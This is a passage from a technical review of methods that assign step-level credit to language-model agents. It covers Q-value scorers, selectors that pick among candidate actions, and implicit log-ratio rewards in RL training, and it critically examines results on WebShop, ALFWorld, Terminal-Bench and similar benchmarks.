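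On WebShop, the four agents scored between 0.30 and 0.58 alone and between 0.60 and 0.64 with the scorer. The scorer seems to have mattered more than the agent, perhaps because a shop page offers few sensible clicks and even a weak agent proposes a good one among five. The agents' scores stayed further apart on HotPotQA, which makes sense if the agent has to read the articles and write the answer itself. The WebShop scorer was also trained on 1,824 instructions from that shop, while GPT-4-turbo had three examples in its prompt. Phi-3-mini's win with a scorer over GPT-4-turbo alone therefore shows the benefit of specialised training, and is weak evidence of the two agents' general ability.

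One can also train the agent itself on the tree-search data. Phi-3-mini scored 0.44 on WebShop and 0.23 on HotPotQA after imitating successful runs, and 0.53 and 0.27 with ETO, the trajectory-level DPO method. The agent with the Q-value model scored higher than both, and the Q-value model is smaller than the agent, so it takes less computation to train. But that agent generated five actions at every step, while the fine-tuned agents generated one, so the extra computation may explain some of the difference.

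In a tougher comparison, Phi-3-mini made five complete attempts at each task, and only the attempt with the highest true reward counted. This *best-of-N* baseline scored 0.50 on WebShop and 0.34 on HotPotQA. The scorer roughly tied with it on HotPotQA, at 0.35, which is a good result because the baseline selects attempts using the true reward, which an agent in real use wouldn't have.

Choosing at every step can work better than choosing among whole runs because the good decisions don't all have to occur in the same run. Suppose a task takes three decisions and the agent gets each right half the time. One run in eight succeeds, and five runs include at least one success 49% of the time. A perfect judge that picks from five candidates at each decision would succeed 91% of the time. The WebShop result is consistent with this explanation. On HotPotQA, there is no sign that choosing at every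 step solved more questions than five ordinary attempts would have.

### How good the scorer has to be

Zhai and colleagues varied the number of candidates and also trained a second scorer on preferences between whole runs. With Phi-3-mini on WebShop, the average rewards were:

| Training data for the scorer | 1 candidate | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 7 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-level pairs | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
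| Trajectory-level pairs | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

With five candidates, the trajectory-level scorer achieved about two thirds of the improvement. This roughly fits the theory, since DPO on whole runs also divides a run's score among its actions. Step-level labels added another 0.11. They led consistently across the row, though the results again come from the same 100 tasks. Increasing the number of candidates from five to seven added almost nothing for either scorer.

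The step-level scorer's accuracy on held-out pairs overstates how well it chooses actions, because picking the best of five is harder than ranking a pair. Suppose one candidate is good and four are bad, and the scores of good and bad actions follow bell curves of equal width. A scorer that ranks 83% of pairs correctly, as on WebShop, would pick the good candidate 61% of the time. One that ranks 67% correctly, as on HotPotQA, would pick it 37% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. Real choices are probably harder still, because the held-out pairs compare an action from the best run with the alternative that has the lowest estimated value, while an agent's five candidates are often similar.

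Zhai and colleagues also plotted the scores of 200 actions from successful runs and 200 from failed ones. The failed runs had more low scores, but the two groups overlapped. Some overlap is inevitable because failed runs contain good actions. The plot is also hard to interpret because it puts actions from different points in a task on one scale, even though baseline scores differ between those points.

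Training took surprisingly little data. On HotPotQA, fewer than 400 pairs, from about 250 questions, were enough for a clear improvement. The data didn't need to come from a strong agent either. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.46 with a scorer trained on its own runs and 0.44 with the one trained on Phi-3-mini's, a difference of two questions. (The paper is inconsistent about how well the scorers rank pairs from an unfamiliar agent: one passage reports slightly lower accuracy than on familiar pairs, and another reports higher.)

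The Q-value model helped more than reflection, a popular technique that prompts an agent to review its earlier actions. Reflection raised GPT-4o-mini's HotPotQA score from 0.31 to 0.39, and combining it with a Q-value model trained on GPT-4o-mini's own runs gave 0.48. Reflection lowered Phi-3-mini's score from 0.20 to 0.15, so it seems to need a more capable agent than the Q-value model does.

### Predicting the value directly

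*QLASS* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to output a Q-value, instead of computing a score from the log-ratio between two models. It adds a small network to a language model and fits the network's output to estimated Q-values with a squared-error loss. Scoring a candidate then takes one pass through one model.

The Q-values come from an exploration tree. An agent that has learned to imitate expert runs makes new attempts that branch off from earlier ones. To save computation, the attempts branch only in the first three to eight steps, depending on the benchmark, and exploration stops along any branch that ended with zero reward. The expert's own run is also in the tree. Values then pass from the ends of the branches back to the root:

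Q(s, a) = r + γ × (highest Q among the actions tried next)

with γ = 0.9. Zhai's group averages the results below an action, while this rule keeps only the best one. It therefore measures what an action could lead to if every later choice were the best in the tree. A single lucky run can determine that. Take the two search queries that succeed with probability 0.6 and 0.2, and give each five runs of equal length. About two times in three, both queries have at least one success, and then they get the same value. What the rule does pick up is speed, because each extra step before a success costs 10% of the value.

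The experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters for both the agent and the scorer, and two candidates per step. The figures are average rewards times 100:

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |
| Best of six runs, by true reward | 67.9 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
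| QLASS | 70.3 | 75.3 | 66.4 | 77.9 | 82.8 |

The gain was notable on ALFWorld, where QLASS completed about 22 more of the 140 seen tasks and 18 more of the 134 unseen ones than taking the best of six full attempts. Taking the best of six barely improved on a single attempt there, probably because the agent kept making the same mistakes. In one example, the agent trained by imitation cooled a lettuce, put it on the counter, and then opened and closed the fridge until it ran out of steps. The Q-value model scored "close fridge" at only 0.10. Favoring faster success helps avoid such repetition.

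The comparison with ETO is not entirely fair. In its pseudocode, QLASS generates several guided runs and keeps the one with the highest true reward. Best-of-six also selects its best run by true reward, so it is comparable with QLASS, but ETO gets only one run. QLASS and best-of-six had equal search budgets in the test, which suggests that QLASS did make more than one run per task.

Lin and colleagues also tested WebShop with 1,000 expert runs instead of 1,938. The imitating agent's score fell to 21.7 and best-of-six reached 47.1, while QLASS still scored 67.3. ETO scored nearly as high, at 66.7, so most of this robustness comes from learning from the agent's own attempts.

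### Software repair with a trained critic

Earlier states are harder to restore in software repair than in WebShop or ALFWorld, so Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues ruled out tree search and used only methods that never return to an earlier state (*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, 2025).

Their scoring model, or *critic*, is a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters, trained by temporal-difference learning on 80,000 complete runs on 6,500 software issues. The runs came from successive versions of an agent, so the researchers put the version's name in the critic's prompt to let it learn how much a position was worth to that version.

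They tested two ways of using the critic on 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified. One picks the best of four candidate actions at each step. The other lets the agent finish several runs and picks the run whose last action has the highest value. No true rewards are involved in either. The agents were a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o, and the figures are success rates in percent:

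| Use of the critic | Fine-tuned Qwen | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Best of four actions at each step | 32.4 | 29.2 |
| Best of five complete runs | 32.3 | 34.0 |
| Both | 40.0 | 40.0 |

(In all rows, an agent that stopped without submitting a solution could start again, up to ten more times.)

The Qwen result for choosing actions is quite reliable. It averages ten repetitions, with a standard error of about one point from run to run, although 50 issues is a small sample of the benchmark. The improvement for GPT-4o is more surprising, because the critic's training data included no runs by that model. With eight candidate actions and 15 runs, the Qwen agent solved 40.8% of the full benchmark, a record for open-weight models at the time.

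Using a Q-value model to choose each action and choosing among complete runs helped more together than either did alone, so they evidently correct different failures. The advantage of choosing actions shrank as the number of complete runs grew, possibly because the unaided agent finds many of the same solutions when it has enough attempts.

Training the critic on targets that mixed its predictions with the final reward (λ = 0.7) worked better than using the final reward alone or relying almost entirely on the next prediction. Discounting late rewards made the agent worse. When the researchers read the runs, they found that a critic with a longer horizon made the agent less likely to skip steps such as reproducing the bug or testing the fix, which take time and earn no immediate reward. The discount in QLASS might therefore be a poor choice for software, even though it suits a game where agents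 mainly fail by wandering around a kitchen.

Adding more candidate actions stopped helping at about eight. Because the critic makes errors, choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates tends to favor actions it overrates. Zainullina and colleagues saw signs of this in failed runs, whose average predicted values rose when the critic chose the actions. They suggest retraining the critic on such runs.

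### When choosing among candidates improves the agent

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained scorer with an off-the-shelf model, the *selector*. At each turn, another language model, the *generator*, proposes N actions, and the selector reads them and picks one. The paper also gives a condition under which any such selector improves the agent.

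An undiscounted version of the condition follows from the first section's result that, if each action has a certain outcome, the advantages along a run add up to R − V(h₁). Here V and the advantages are those of the generator acting alone, but the sum is the same whoever chose the actions. Now average both sides over the runs that the generator and selector produce together. The average of R is their expected reward, and V(h₁) is the generator's expected reward alone. So

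expected reward with selector − expected reward alone = average total advantage of the selected actions

If the environment is partly random, luck adds a term to each run that averages to zero. The selector helps exactly when the total on the right is positive. Bhandari and colleagues prove the discounted version, in which later steps count for less.

The selector can make mistakes at some steps and still help the agent, as long as its good choices outweigh them on average over the situations that the guided agent actually reaches. But one serious mistake can cancel many small improvements. For example, a choice that lowers the chance of success by 0.2 offsets ten choices that each raise it by 0.02.

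Generating more candidates does not by itself improve the agent's choices. The generator's average advantage at any point is zero by definition, so a random pick from its candidates also has an average advantage of zero. In the two-query example, the agent alone succeeds 40% of the time, and a random selector leaves that rate unchanged however many candidates it gets. A perfect selector with five candidates finds query A in 31 cases out of 32, which raises success to 58.75%.

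The condition is a rather weak guarantee. The average advantage is the improvement itself, so checking the condition directly is about as hard as measuring whether the agent got better. Bhandari and colleagues measured the improvement.

### A general model as the selector

They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 difficult tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands in a terminal, with four attempts at each task. The generators were K2-Horizon, with 375 billion parameters, and Qwen3.6, with 35 billion. The selectors were Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. At each turn the selector saw the task, the history and all the candidates, but not the generator's reasoning. The success rates below average over the two selectors, and the last column counts the text that both models write:

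| Generator | Candidates | Success, % | Turns per attempt | Output tokens, relative to one candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3 | 70 | 1 |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9 | 41 | 3.6–3.9 |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7 | 34–37 | 5.6–6.3 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5 | 65 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8 | 40–41 | 5.2–5.7 |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2 | 34 | 8.2–8.7 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 5–10%. Averaged over the selectors, the gains are 3.4 to 7.7 percentage points, equivalent to three to seven tasks. Using two candidate actions worked about as well as using one, and for K2-Horizon, using eight worked no better than using four.

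The two generators improved for different reasons. The selector mostly kept K2-Horizon from getting stuck. With four candidates, the share of attempts that ran out of context fell from 4.2% to 1.1%, and agent errors fell from 2.2% to 1.0%, but wrong submissions hardly changed, going from 20.2% to 19.5%. Qwen3.6 submitted fewer wrong solutions, with the rate falling from 44.9% to 34.6% with eight candidates.

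Runs also became much shorter. The selectors favoured editing a file or running a test over only reading something, and they avoided repeats of failed commands. They also favoured long actions that chain several commands together, so runs took fewer turns partly because each turn did more. A language-model judge found less looping in the guided runs, including those that failed. The judge was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the two selectors, so its assessment isn't fully independent.

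### How much depends on a stronger selector

Both selectors were better at these tasks than the generators. Kimi-K3 succeeds on about 88% of Terminal-Bench tasks by itself, according to public results with different agent software, while K2-Horizon with a selector reached at most 78%. Anyone who can run Kimi-K3 as a selector could let it do the task instead. That might not take more tokens. As a selector for K2-Horizon, Kimi-K3 wrote 67,000 to 69,000 tokens per attempt, close to the 72,000 that K2-Horizon wrote when it did the whole task alone. Bhandari and colleagues didn't try a selector weaker than the generator, so their experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing from the benefit of a better model's advice.

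A concurrent paper does separate them. Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Harness*, kept the generator fixed and changed only the selector. The generator was TMAX-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters trained for terminal tasks. In some tests the same model also served as the selector, and in others GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, did the selecting. The table gives success rates in percent on TerminalBench-Lite, with three runs per task:

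| Selector | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None (one candidate) | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| TMAX-9B, sees all candidates at once | 49.3 | 51.0 |
| TMAX-9B, compares them in pairs | 54.4 | 54.8 |
| TMAX-9B trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons, in pairs | 55.4 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, sees all candidates at once | 64.6 | 68.0 |

When eight candidates were shown to the selector at once, GPT-5.6 Sol added 18 points and TMAX-9B added one. Most of the 18-point gain therefore came from using the stronger selector. Comparing candidates in pairs improved self-selection, but it still achieved only about a quarter of that gain.

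GPT-5.6 Sol could pick only commands that TMAX-9B had written, so TMAX-9B must have been producing good actions that it couldn't identify. But choosing among eight actions at each of many turns can influence the whole plan, so some of the knowledge behind the extra successes probably came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

A stronger selector is not always necessary, though. Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, raised its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 50.9% to 56.2% by comparing its own candidates in pairs. K2-Horizon gained about as much on the same benchmark from stronger selectors that were given all the candidates at once. The setups differ too much for an exact comparison, but the similar gains suggest that a large model can judge its own proposals fairly well. Across seven combinations of model and benchmark, self-selection in pairs raised the success rate in six and left it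 unchanged in one.

Kang and colleagues compared the small selector's choices with GPT-5.6 Sol's on recorded runs to see where the selector fell short. After the extra training, agreement rose from 59% to 75% on pairs and from 39% to 58% on the best of eight candidates. Two thirds of the trained selector's clear errors involved what a command would do or whether it could run in the current environment. Agreement was lower later in a run, when the selector has to keep track of more changes. These figures measure agreement with GPT-5.6 Sol, which itself makes mistakes.

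### What the extra candidates cost

With five candidates per step, the agent in Zhai's system generates about five times as much text. Scoring them adds passes through two small models, neither of which generates text. Zainullina and colleagues note that most of the cost of a long run often comes from reading the history rather than generating output. A system that keeps the processed history in memory can reuse it for all the candidates.

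A selector that reasons in words takes more compute. In Bhandari's experiments, eight candidates made K2-Horizon write 4.6 to 4.8 times as much, rather than eight times, because the runs were shorter. These ratios exclude the selector's own text and the history it has to read at every turn.

Comparing eight candidates in pairs requires 28 comparisons. TMAX-9B wrote about 126,000 tokens per run to make them, against 600 when it saw all eight candidates at once. Kang and colleagues then tried having the selector answer only "A" or "B", without reasoning. With TMAX-9B, total token use fell by more than a fifth and success rose, but success fell with the 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions.

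Whether whole runs are a better use of the money depends on the selector. Choosing actions with the trained TMAX-9B selector scored 57.1%, which matched choosing the best of five complete runs, for about a third of the estimated token cost. Using TMAX-9B to choose actions within each of three runs and then choosing the best run scored 66.3%, while choosing among seven ordinary runs scored 59.2% and cost more. In all these comparisons, TMAX-9B also chose among the completed runs, without seeing the true rewards. Each whole run also needs its own copy of the environment, which an agent working on someone's only computer doesn't have.

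An agent can also use more computation where it seems likely to matter. In *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a single model proposes steps and scores the progress each one makes, and the method concentrates on the most promising branches as the budget runs down. On questions that require several searches, it beat parallel attempts with four times the resources. The method has to return to earlier positions, which is easy when the agent only looks things up. For terminal agents, Bhandari and colleagues suggest calling the selector at only a few turns, but have not yet tested how to pick those turns.

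## Can log-probability differences supply the rewards for training the agent?

A Q-value model can use log-ratio scores to pick among candidate actions without changing the agent's weights. The scores can also serve as rewards for training the agent, which then needs neither extra candidates nor a scorer. Training requires more accurate scores than picking does. To pick one of five candidates, the scores only need to rank them correctly, and a mistake affects only one step. Reinforcement learning changes the agent in proportion to its rewards, so the sizes of the scores matter too, and a persistent error keeps pushing the agent towards a bad action. The scores do suit training well in one respect, because reinforcement learning weights each action by its advantage, and under ideal conditions the log-ratio score is already an advantage.

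### Implicit process rewards for single answers

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed how to get scores for the parts of an answer from labels on whole answers. Let S be the sum of β log [π_φ / π_ref] over all tokens of an answer, where π_φ is the scorer in training, and let R be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The scorer can train on single answers, without pairs, by minimising

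L = −R log σ(S) − (1 − R) log(1 − σ(S))

The running total up to a token then estimates Q, and each token's score estimates how much that token changed the expected result. Differences in S are more reliable than its absolute level. If the reference model solves a question nine times out of ten and nothing distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, the loss is lowest at S = log 9, or about 2.2. But the average log-ratio score of the reference model's own answers can't be positive, so no scorer can reach that level.

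PRIME, from *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), turns these token scores into rewards for reinforcement learning. As the model improves, its answers would become less and less like a fixed scorer's training data, so PRIME keeps training the scorer on the model's latest answers. This training still requires only a label for each whole answer.

### How iStar trains an agent and its scorer together

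Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, adapt the idea to agents and give one reward to each step instead of each token. Their method, iStar, repeats the following round:

1. The agent attempts each task eight times.
2. The outcome reward sorts the runs into good and bad ones, and the method forms pairs of one good and one bad run on the same task.
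3. The scorer π_φ trains on these pairs with the trajectory-level DPO loss. The reference model is π_old, the agent as it was when it produced the runs.
4. Every action in every run gets a step reward.
5. The method combines the step rewards with the outcome rewards and updates the agent.

The step reward is the action's log-ratio score against that reference model:

r(h, a) = β log [π_φ(a | h) / π_old(a | h)]

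with β = 0.05. When iStar runs on top of GRPO, the usual GRPO credit for the whole run, A_episode, stays as it was. iStar adds a second advantage for the single step:

A_step = (r − mean of all step rewards in the group) / standard deviation

A = A_episode + α A_step

with α = 1. The step advantage uses only the action's own score and doesn't add up the scores of later steps. This agrees with the recommendation by Knox and colleagues to use a learned advantage directly.

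In the four shopping runs from the first section, query A succeeded once and failed once, and so did query B. GRPO gave each query +1 in its successful run and −1 in its failed one. If the scorer rates A above B and, for simplicity, the query is the only step, the step advantages are +1 for A and −1 for B. Adding these to GRPO's values gives A +2 in its successful run and 0 in its failed one, and gives B 0 and −2. These four runs contain no evidence that A is better, so the scorer must have learned it from earlier groups, and iStar adds this memory to GRPO.

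The timing of the scorer's training matters for the same reason. In the paper's introduction, the updated scorer rates the runs, but the method section and pseudocode use the scorer from before the update. If a scorer has just trained on a run's result, its step rewards could partly repeat that result. The earlier scorer's ratings don't depend on how the run ended, but it gives every action a score of zero in the first round if the scorer and the agent start as the same model.

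The reference model changes as the agent trains, so a step reward measures what the scorer has learned that the agent hasn't. If the agent picks query A half the time and the scorer gives it a probability of 0.8, the step rewards are +0.023 for A and −0.046 for B. Once the agent also picks A 80% of the time, both rewards are zero. However, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the remaining differences, even if they are mostly noise. In a group where all eight runs succeed, the episode advantages are zero and the step rewards alone determine the update. Such a group also can't correct the scorer, because it has no failed run to pair with a successful one.

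### Where the theory needs a deterministic environment

Liu and colleagues show that their loss is a Bradley-Terry model in which a run's score is the sum of its step rewards. This holds in any environment. But the step rewards are advantages for the actual outcome reward only if the values of the intermediate positions cancel along each run, which requires every action to have only one possible result. The iStar paper doesn't state this condition, but *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) states it in the proof for a very similar loss.

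WebShop and the box-pushing game Sokoban meet the condition. SOTOPIA, a simulation in which two language models converse, each given a private goal, does not, because the other model can reply to the same remark in different ways. Good results on SOTOPIA would therefore support the method but not this part of the theory.

The derivation also assumes a fixed reference model and a fully trained scorer. In iStar, the reference changes every round, and the scorer carries over what it learned against earlier references. In the visual version of Sokoban, the agent started from a vision-language model and the scorer from a text model, so their log-ratios must have differed from zero before either had learned anything about the game.

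### Results with iStar

The main experiments used models with 7 billion parameters and three training runs per method. RLOO, in the table, is a close relative of GRPO whose baseline for each run is the average reward of the other runs in the group. GiGPO, the method of Feng and colleagues, compares actions that different runs took in the same state. The success rates are in percent:

| Method | WebShop success | Visual Sokoban success | WebShop score |
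|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.5 | 14.1 | 47.3 |
| RLOO | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 | 87.6 ± 4.7 |
| GRPO | 80.1 ± 1.7 | 85.6 ± 2.8 | 89.3 ± 2.8 |
| PRIME | 81.5 ± 1.8 | not run | 91.3 ± 0.6 |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 | 91.2 ± 1.5 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 | 93.6 ± 1.0 |

Adding iStar to RLOO raised WebShop success by 9.1 points, far more than the spread between training runs. iStar led PRIME by 5 points, and their ranges don't quite overlap. It led GiGPO by 2.4 points, which is less than either method's spread, so WebShop doesn't show that iStar is better than GiGPO. On Sokoban, it led GiGPO by nearly 6 points, well outside the spread. Credit for single steps plausibly matters more in Sokoban, because a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. All these figures use each method's best validation score during training, which favours methods whose results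 fluctuate.

On SOTOPIA, GPT-4o rated from 0 to 10 how well the agent achieved its goal. The paper reports gains of 14% and 48% over GRPO in hard scenarios, but the ratings differ by 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%. With Llama 3.1 as the agent and GPT-4o as its partner, the rating rose from 6.68 ± 0.03 to 7.16 ± 0.14, a clear gain. When Llama talked to a copy of itself, the rating rose from 7.92 ± 0.08 to 8.06 ± 0.11, and the ranges overlap. Across all scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, both trained agents improved by more than the spread.

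The SOTOPIA experiments also tested whether reinforcement learning is necessary, since the scorer is itself a language model that could act as the agent. In the hard self-chat scenarios, an agent trained by DPO on fresh pairs of whole conversations scored 6.68, well below the 7.92 scored with GRPO. Most of the benefit therefore came from reinforcement learning with the outcome reward, and the step rewards added a little.

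The ablations are less reliable because each uses only one training run, and the full method's run was lucky, reaching 89.1% on WebShop compared with an average of 86.5%. RLOO alone reached 76.6%. Rewarding tokens instead of steps gave 82.0%, and adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before calculating a single advantage gave 81.3%. In Sokoban, hand-written step rewards, such as a point for each box pushed onto a target, raised success only from 85.9% to 87.5%, while iStar reached 93.0%.

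WebShop success also depended heavily on the weight α. It was 79.7% at α = 0.5, 89.1% at α = 1 and 78.1% at α = 2, so a poorly chosen weight removed the advantage over GRPO. Restoring the KL penalty on the agent lowered success to 82.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a successful agent may have to behave very differently from the original language model, which the penalty discourages.

Step rewards require training a second model and keeping it in memory, but most of the computing time goes into running the agent. iStar matched RLOO's final WebShop score in about half the training steps, and its runs became shorter, which offset some of the extra computation.

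### A critic that knows the reference solution

iStar's scorer gets the same information as the agent. Zhou and colleagues instead give theirs something the agent won't have when it is in use, such as the reference solution. They call this scorer a *critic*. It exists only during training, so the finished agent doesn't depend on the extra information.

The ColBench benchmark tests whether an agent can find out what a person wants. In the backend tasks, the agent gets a vague description of a Python function and can ask a simulated user about the details for up to ten rounds. The user is a language model with access to the reference code. Ten hidden unit tests then check whether the agent's function is correct. In the frontend tasks, the agent writes a web page, and the user describes how it differs from a reference page. The reward is the similarity between the two pages, measured with an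 image model.

The critic for the backend tasks scores a turn of L tokens by

A(h, a, c) = (1/L) Σ log [π_θ(token | h, c) / π_ref(token | h, c)]

where c is the reference code, and each token's probability also depends on the tokens before it. The critic trains on pairs of complete conversations, like the scorer in iStar. At each turn of the recorded conversations, the agent then proposes 16 replies. The critic ranks them, and the agent trains by step-level DPO on pairs of one reply from the top half and one from the bottom half. This second stage needs no further conversations, which is useful when the users are real people.

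Suppose the agent asks whether the function should round its result. If the reference code rounds, the critic can score the question as useful immediately, whereas an outcome reward arrives only after the whole conversation. But the critic might also give a high score to an agent that guesses the hidden detail without asking. Zhou and colleagues prove that exact advantages don't have this problem on average. The guess is right for some tasks and wrong for others that start with the same description, and averaging over these tasks gives the ordinary advantage. The proof is for a plain policy gradient, but they train the agent with DPO on a learned critic's rankings.

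The proof that advantages can be learned from preferences between whole runs mistakenly equates the sum of a run's advantages with its reward, omitting V, the value of the starting state. The error is harmless because both runs in a pair start from the same state, so the missing term cancels. The proof also assumes a deterministic environment, an assumption that fails if the simulated user's replies vary. Giving the critic the reference code probably helps here too, because the critic can then better predict the user's answers.

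These are the backend results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

| Training | Unit tests passed, % | Tasks solved, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 22.4 |
| Imitation of successful runs | 40.9 | 28.2 |
| DPO on whole conversations | 48.0 | 34.4 |
| SWEET-RL | 56.8 | 40.4 |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference code | 44.0 | 31.2 |
| SWEET-RL, critic with a numerical output | 45.3 | 36.2 |
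| SWEET-RL, without dividing by length | 4.2 | 3.6 |

SWEET-RL solved 40.4% of the backend tasks, the same as GPT-4o and 6 points more than DPO trained on whole conversations. With 1,000 test tasks, the standard error of the difference from DPO is about 2 points, though the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. On the frontend tasks, SWEET-RL's pages were closer to the reference than GPT-4o's in 48.2% of cases, compared with 42.8% for DPO's pages. The frontend critic took images as input and used a numerical output instead of log-probabilities, so only the backend result is evidence about log-ratio scores.

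When the critic lacked the reference code, the agent did slightly worse than one trained with DPO on whole conversations. The gain therefore came from the extra information, and splitting the outcome among turns was not enough. When the critic had the reference code, log-probabilities worked better than a numerical output. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between scoring with log-probabilities and next-word prediction, which the model learned first.

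Dividing by length departs from the theory, in which a turn's advantage is the sum of its token scores. But without this division, the agent wrote shorter and shorter replies until it solved almost nothing. The critic also needs plenty of data. With 3,000 recorded conversations instead of 15,000, SWEET-RL did worse than DPO.

### Dividing a conversation's reward among its turns

*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces *implicit turn-wise policy optimisation* (ITPO), which trains its scorer with the same loss as PRIME but adds up the token scores within each turn. Liu and colleagues say that this loss works only for win-or-lose tasks, but ITPO applies it to rewards anywhere between 0 and 1. In one tutoring conversation, the turn totals identified the most important turn after 20 updates, while the scores of single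 tokens were still fluctuating.

The size of the sums drifts during training, so a normalised version of ITPO uses them only to divide up the outcome reward R. Turn k receives

R × exp(Sₖ/η) / Σ exp(Sⱼ/η)

where Sₖ is the turn's score and η controls how evenly the method shares the reward. With scores of 0.2, 0 and 0 and η = 0.1, a successful conversation gives its three turns 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. A conversation with a reward of 0 gives every turn 0, so the scores can't separate its mistake from its sensible turns.

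The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to tutor simulated students, draft documents and advise simulated patients. These are the results with RLOO:

| Source of credit | Tutoring accuracy, % | Tokens per tutoring session | Document similarity | Diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward for every turn | 29.1 | 1,440 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| PRIME | 29.8 | 1,540 | 41.0 | 61.4 |
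| ITPO | 29.1 | 580 | 44.6 | 68.4 |
| Normalised ITPO | 32.5 | 620 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

The paper's largest gain, 34.4% on tutoring, is in a score that also penalises length. Accuracy rose by only 3.4 points, and it didn't rise with plain ITPO. Most of the improvement came from the tutor writing less than half as much. The paper doesn't report the spread of any of these figures.

Wang and colleagues also compared ITPO's turn-level credit with expert judgements, a check few papers make. Three experts marked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations. ITPO's highest- and lowest-scoring turns matched 47 of the 64 marks, and the normalised version's matched 48. Random choice would match about 16. Gemini 3.0 Pro matched 58 by reading the conversations. The scores clearly contain information about single turns, but the experts judged the quality of each response, not its effect on the outcome.

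### Comparing a model with itself after a hint

All the scorers above learn from outcomes by changing their weights. A log-ratio can also come from a single model given two prompts, one of which contains a hint.

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses another language model to write advice for a given step after the run has ended, based on what followed that step. The advice might be to pick up the green key before going to the grey box. The log-ratio compares the probability of each action with and without the advice, so an action that the advice makes more likely gets a positive advantage. The method averages these estimates over several runs and then trains the agent to act as if it had received the advice.

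The researchers tested the estimates in a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other, where they could calculate the true advantages. Estimates from about 10 runs were as accurate as Monte Carlo estimates from about 1,000. So few runs were enough because language models already know about keys and doors, and the same may not hold for less familiar tasks. On four tasks in the grid world BabyAI, an agent with 3 billion parameters learned from about a tenth as many environment steps as PPO needed with a model of similar size. That count doesn't include the computation used by GPT-4o mini, which wrote advice for every step. The agent also had a second stage of training on the real rewards.

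The paper's theorem guarantees only that, for any two policies, some reward function exists for which their log-ratio gives the advantages. Whether that function is the right reward depends on the advice. In one test, the agent still learned when 30% of the advice was wrong. The calculation also requires a list of all possible actions, which is available in BabyAI but not for an agent that writes free text.

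AgentOPSD, from Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOPSD*, uses a written *skill* as its hint, a description of useful subgoals that the method looks up for the task during training. The model with the skill in its prompt is the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. The gap for a turn is

e = log [π(a | h, skill) / π(a | h)]

If the skill made the model act exactly as it does in its successful runs, e would equal log(Q/V) by Bayes' rule. For the two search queries, with V = 0.4, e would be +0.41 for A and −0.69 for B.

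AgentOPSD then keeps a running estimate of the chance of success. It starts from the group's success rate, converts this to log-odds, and adds each turn's gap, gradually discounting older gaps. A turn's credit depends on how much it changes the estimate. Query A raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.5, and query B lowers it to 0.25. The true chances are 0.6 and 0.2, so both changes are in the right direction but too small. If the estimate were already 0.95, query A's gap would raise it by less than 0.02 instead of 0.1, because success already seems almost certain.

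This credit multiplies the GRPO advantage by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, so a misleading log-probability gap can't penalize a step in a successful run. But a useless step in that run also gets positive credit, whereas iStar can give it negative credit.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, AgentOPSD reached 89.1% on ALFWorld and 79.7% on WebShop, compared with 81.2% and 72.6% for GRPO. Among other methods that use the same skills, one reached 88.4% on ALFWorld and another scored higher than AgentOPSD on WebShop, at 82.8%. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs.

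The log-probability gap between teacher and student was of little use without the episode's outcome. A student trained only to match its teacher scored 32.8% on ALFWorld. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) identifies a general weakness of such training: the teacher rates each token without information about how the episode ends. The gap shows where the teacher and student would act differently, but it indicates which actions lead to success only if the teacher's probabilities already reflect what tends to work later in the episode.

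Using each turn's raw gap instead of the change in the running estimate gave 82.8% on ALFWorld, barely more than GRPO. Wang and colleagues conclude that a gap is useful for assigning credit only when considered together with the turns before it. They may be right, but results ranged from 82.0% to 89.1% with no consistent pattern when the discount on older gaps was changed, so a 6-point difference between single training runs is weak evidence.

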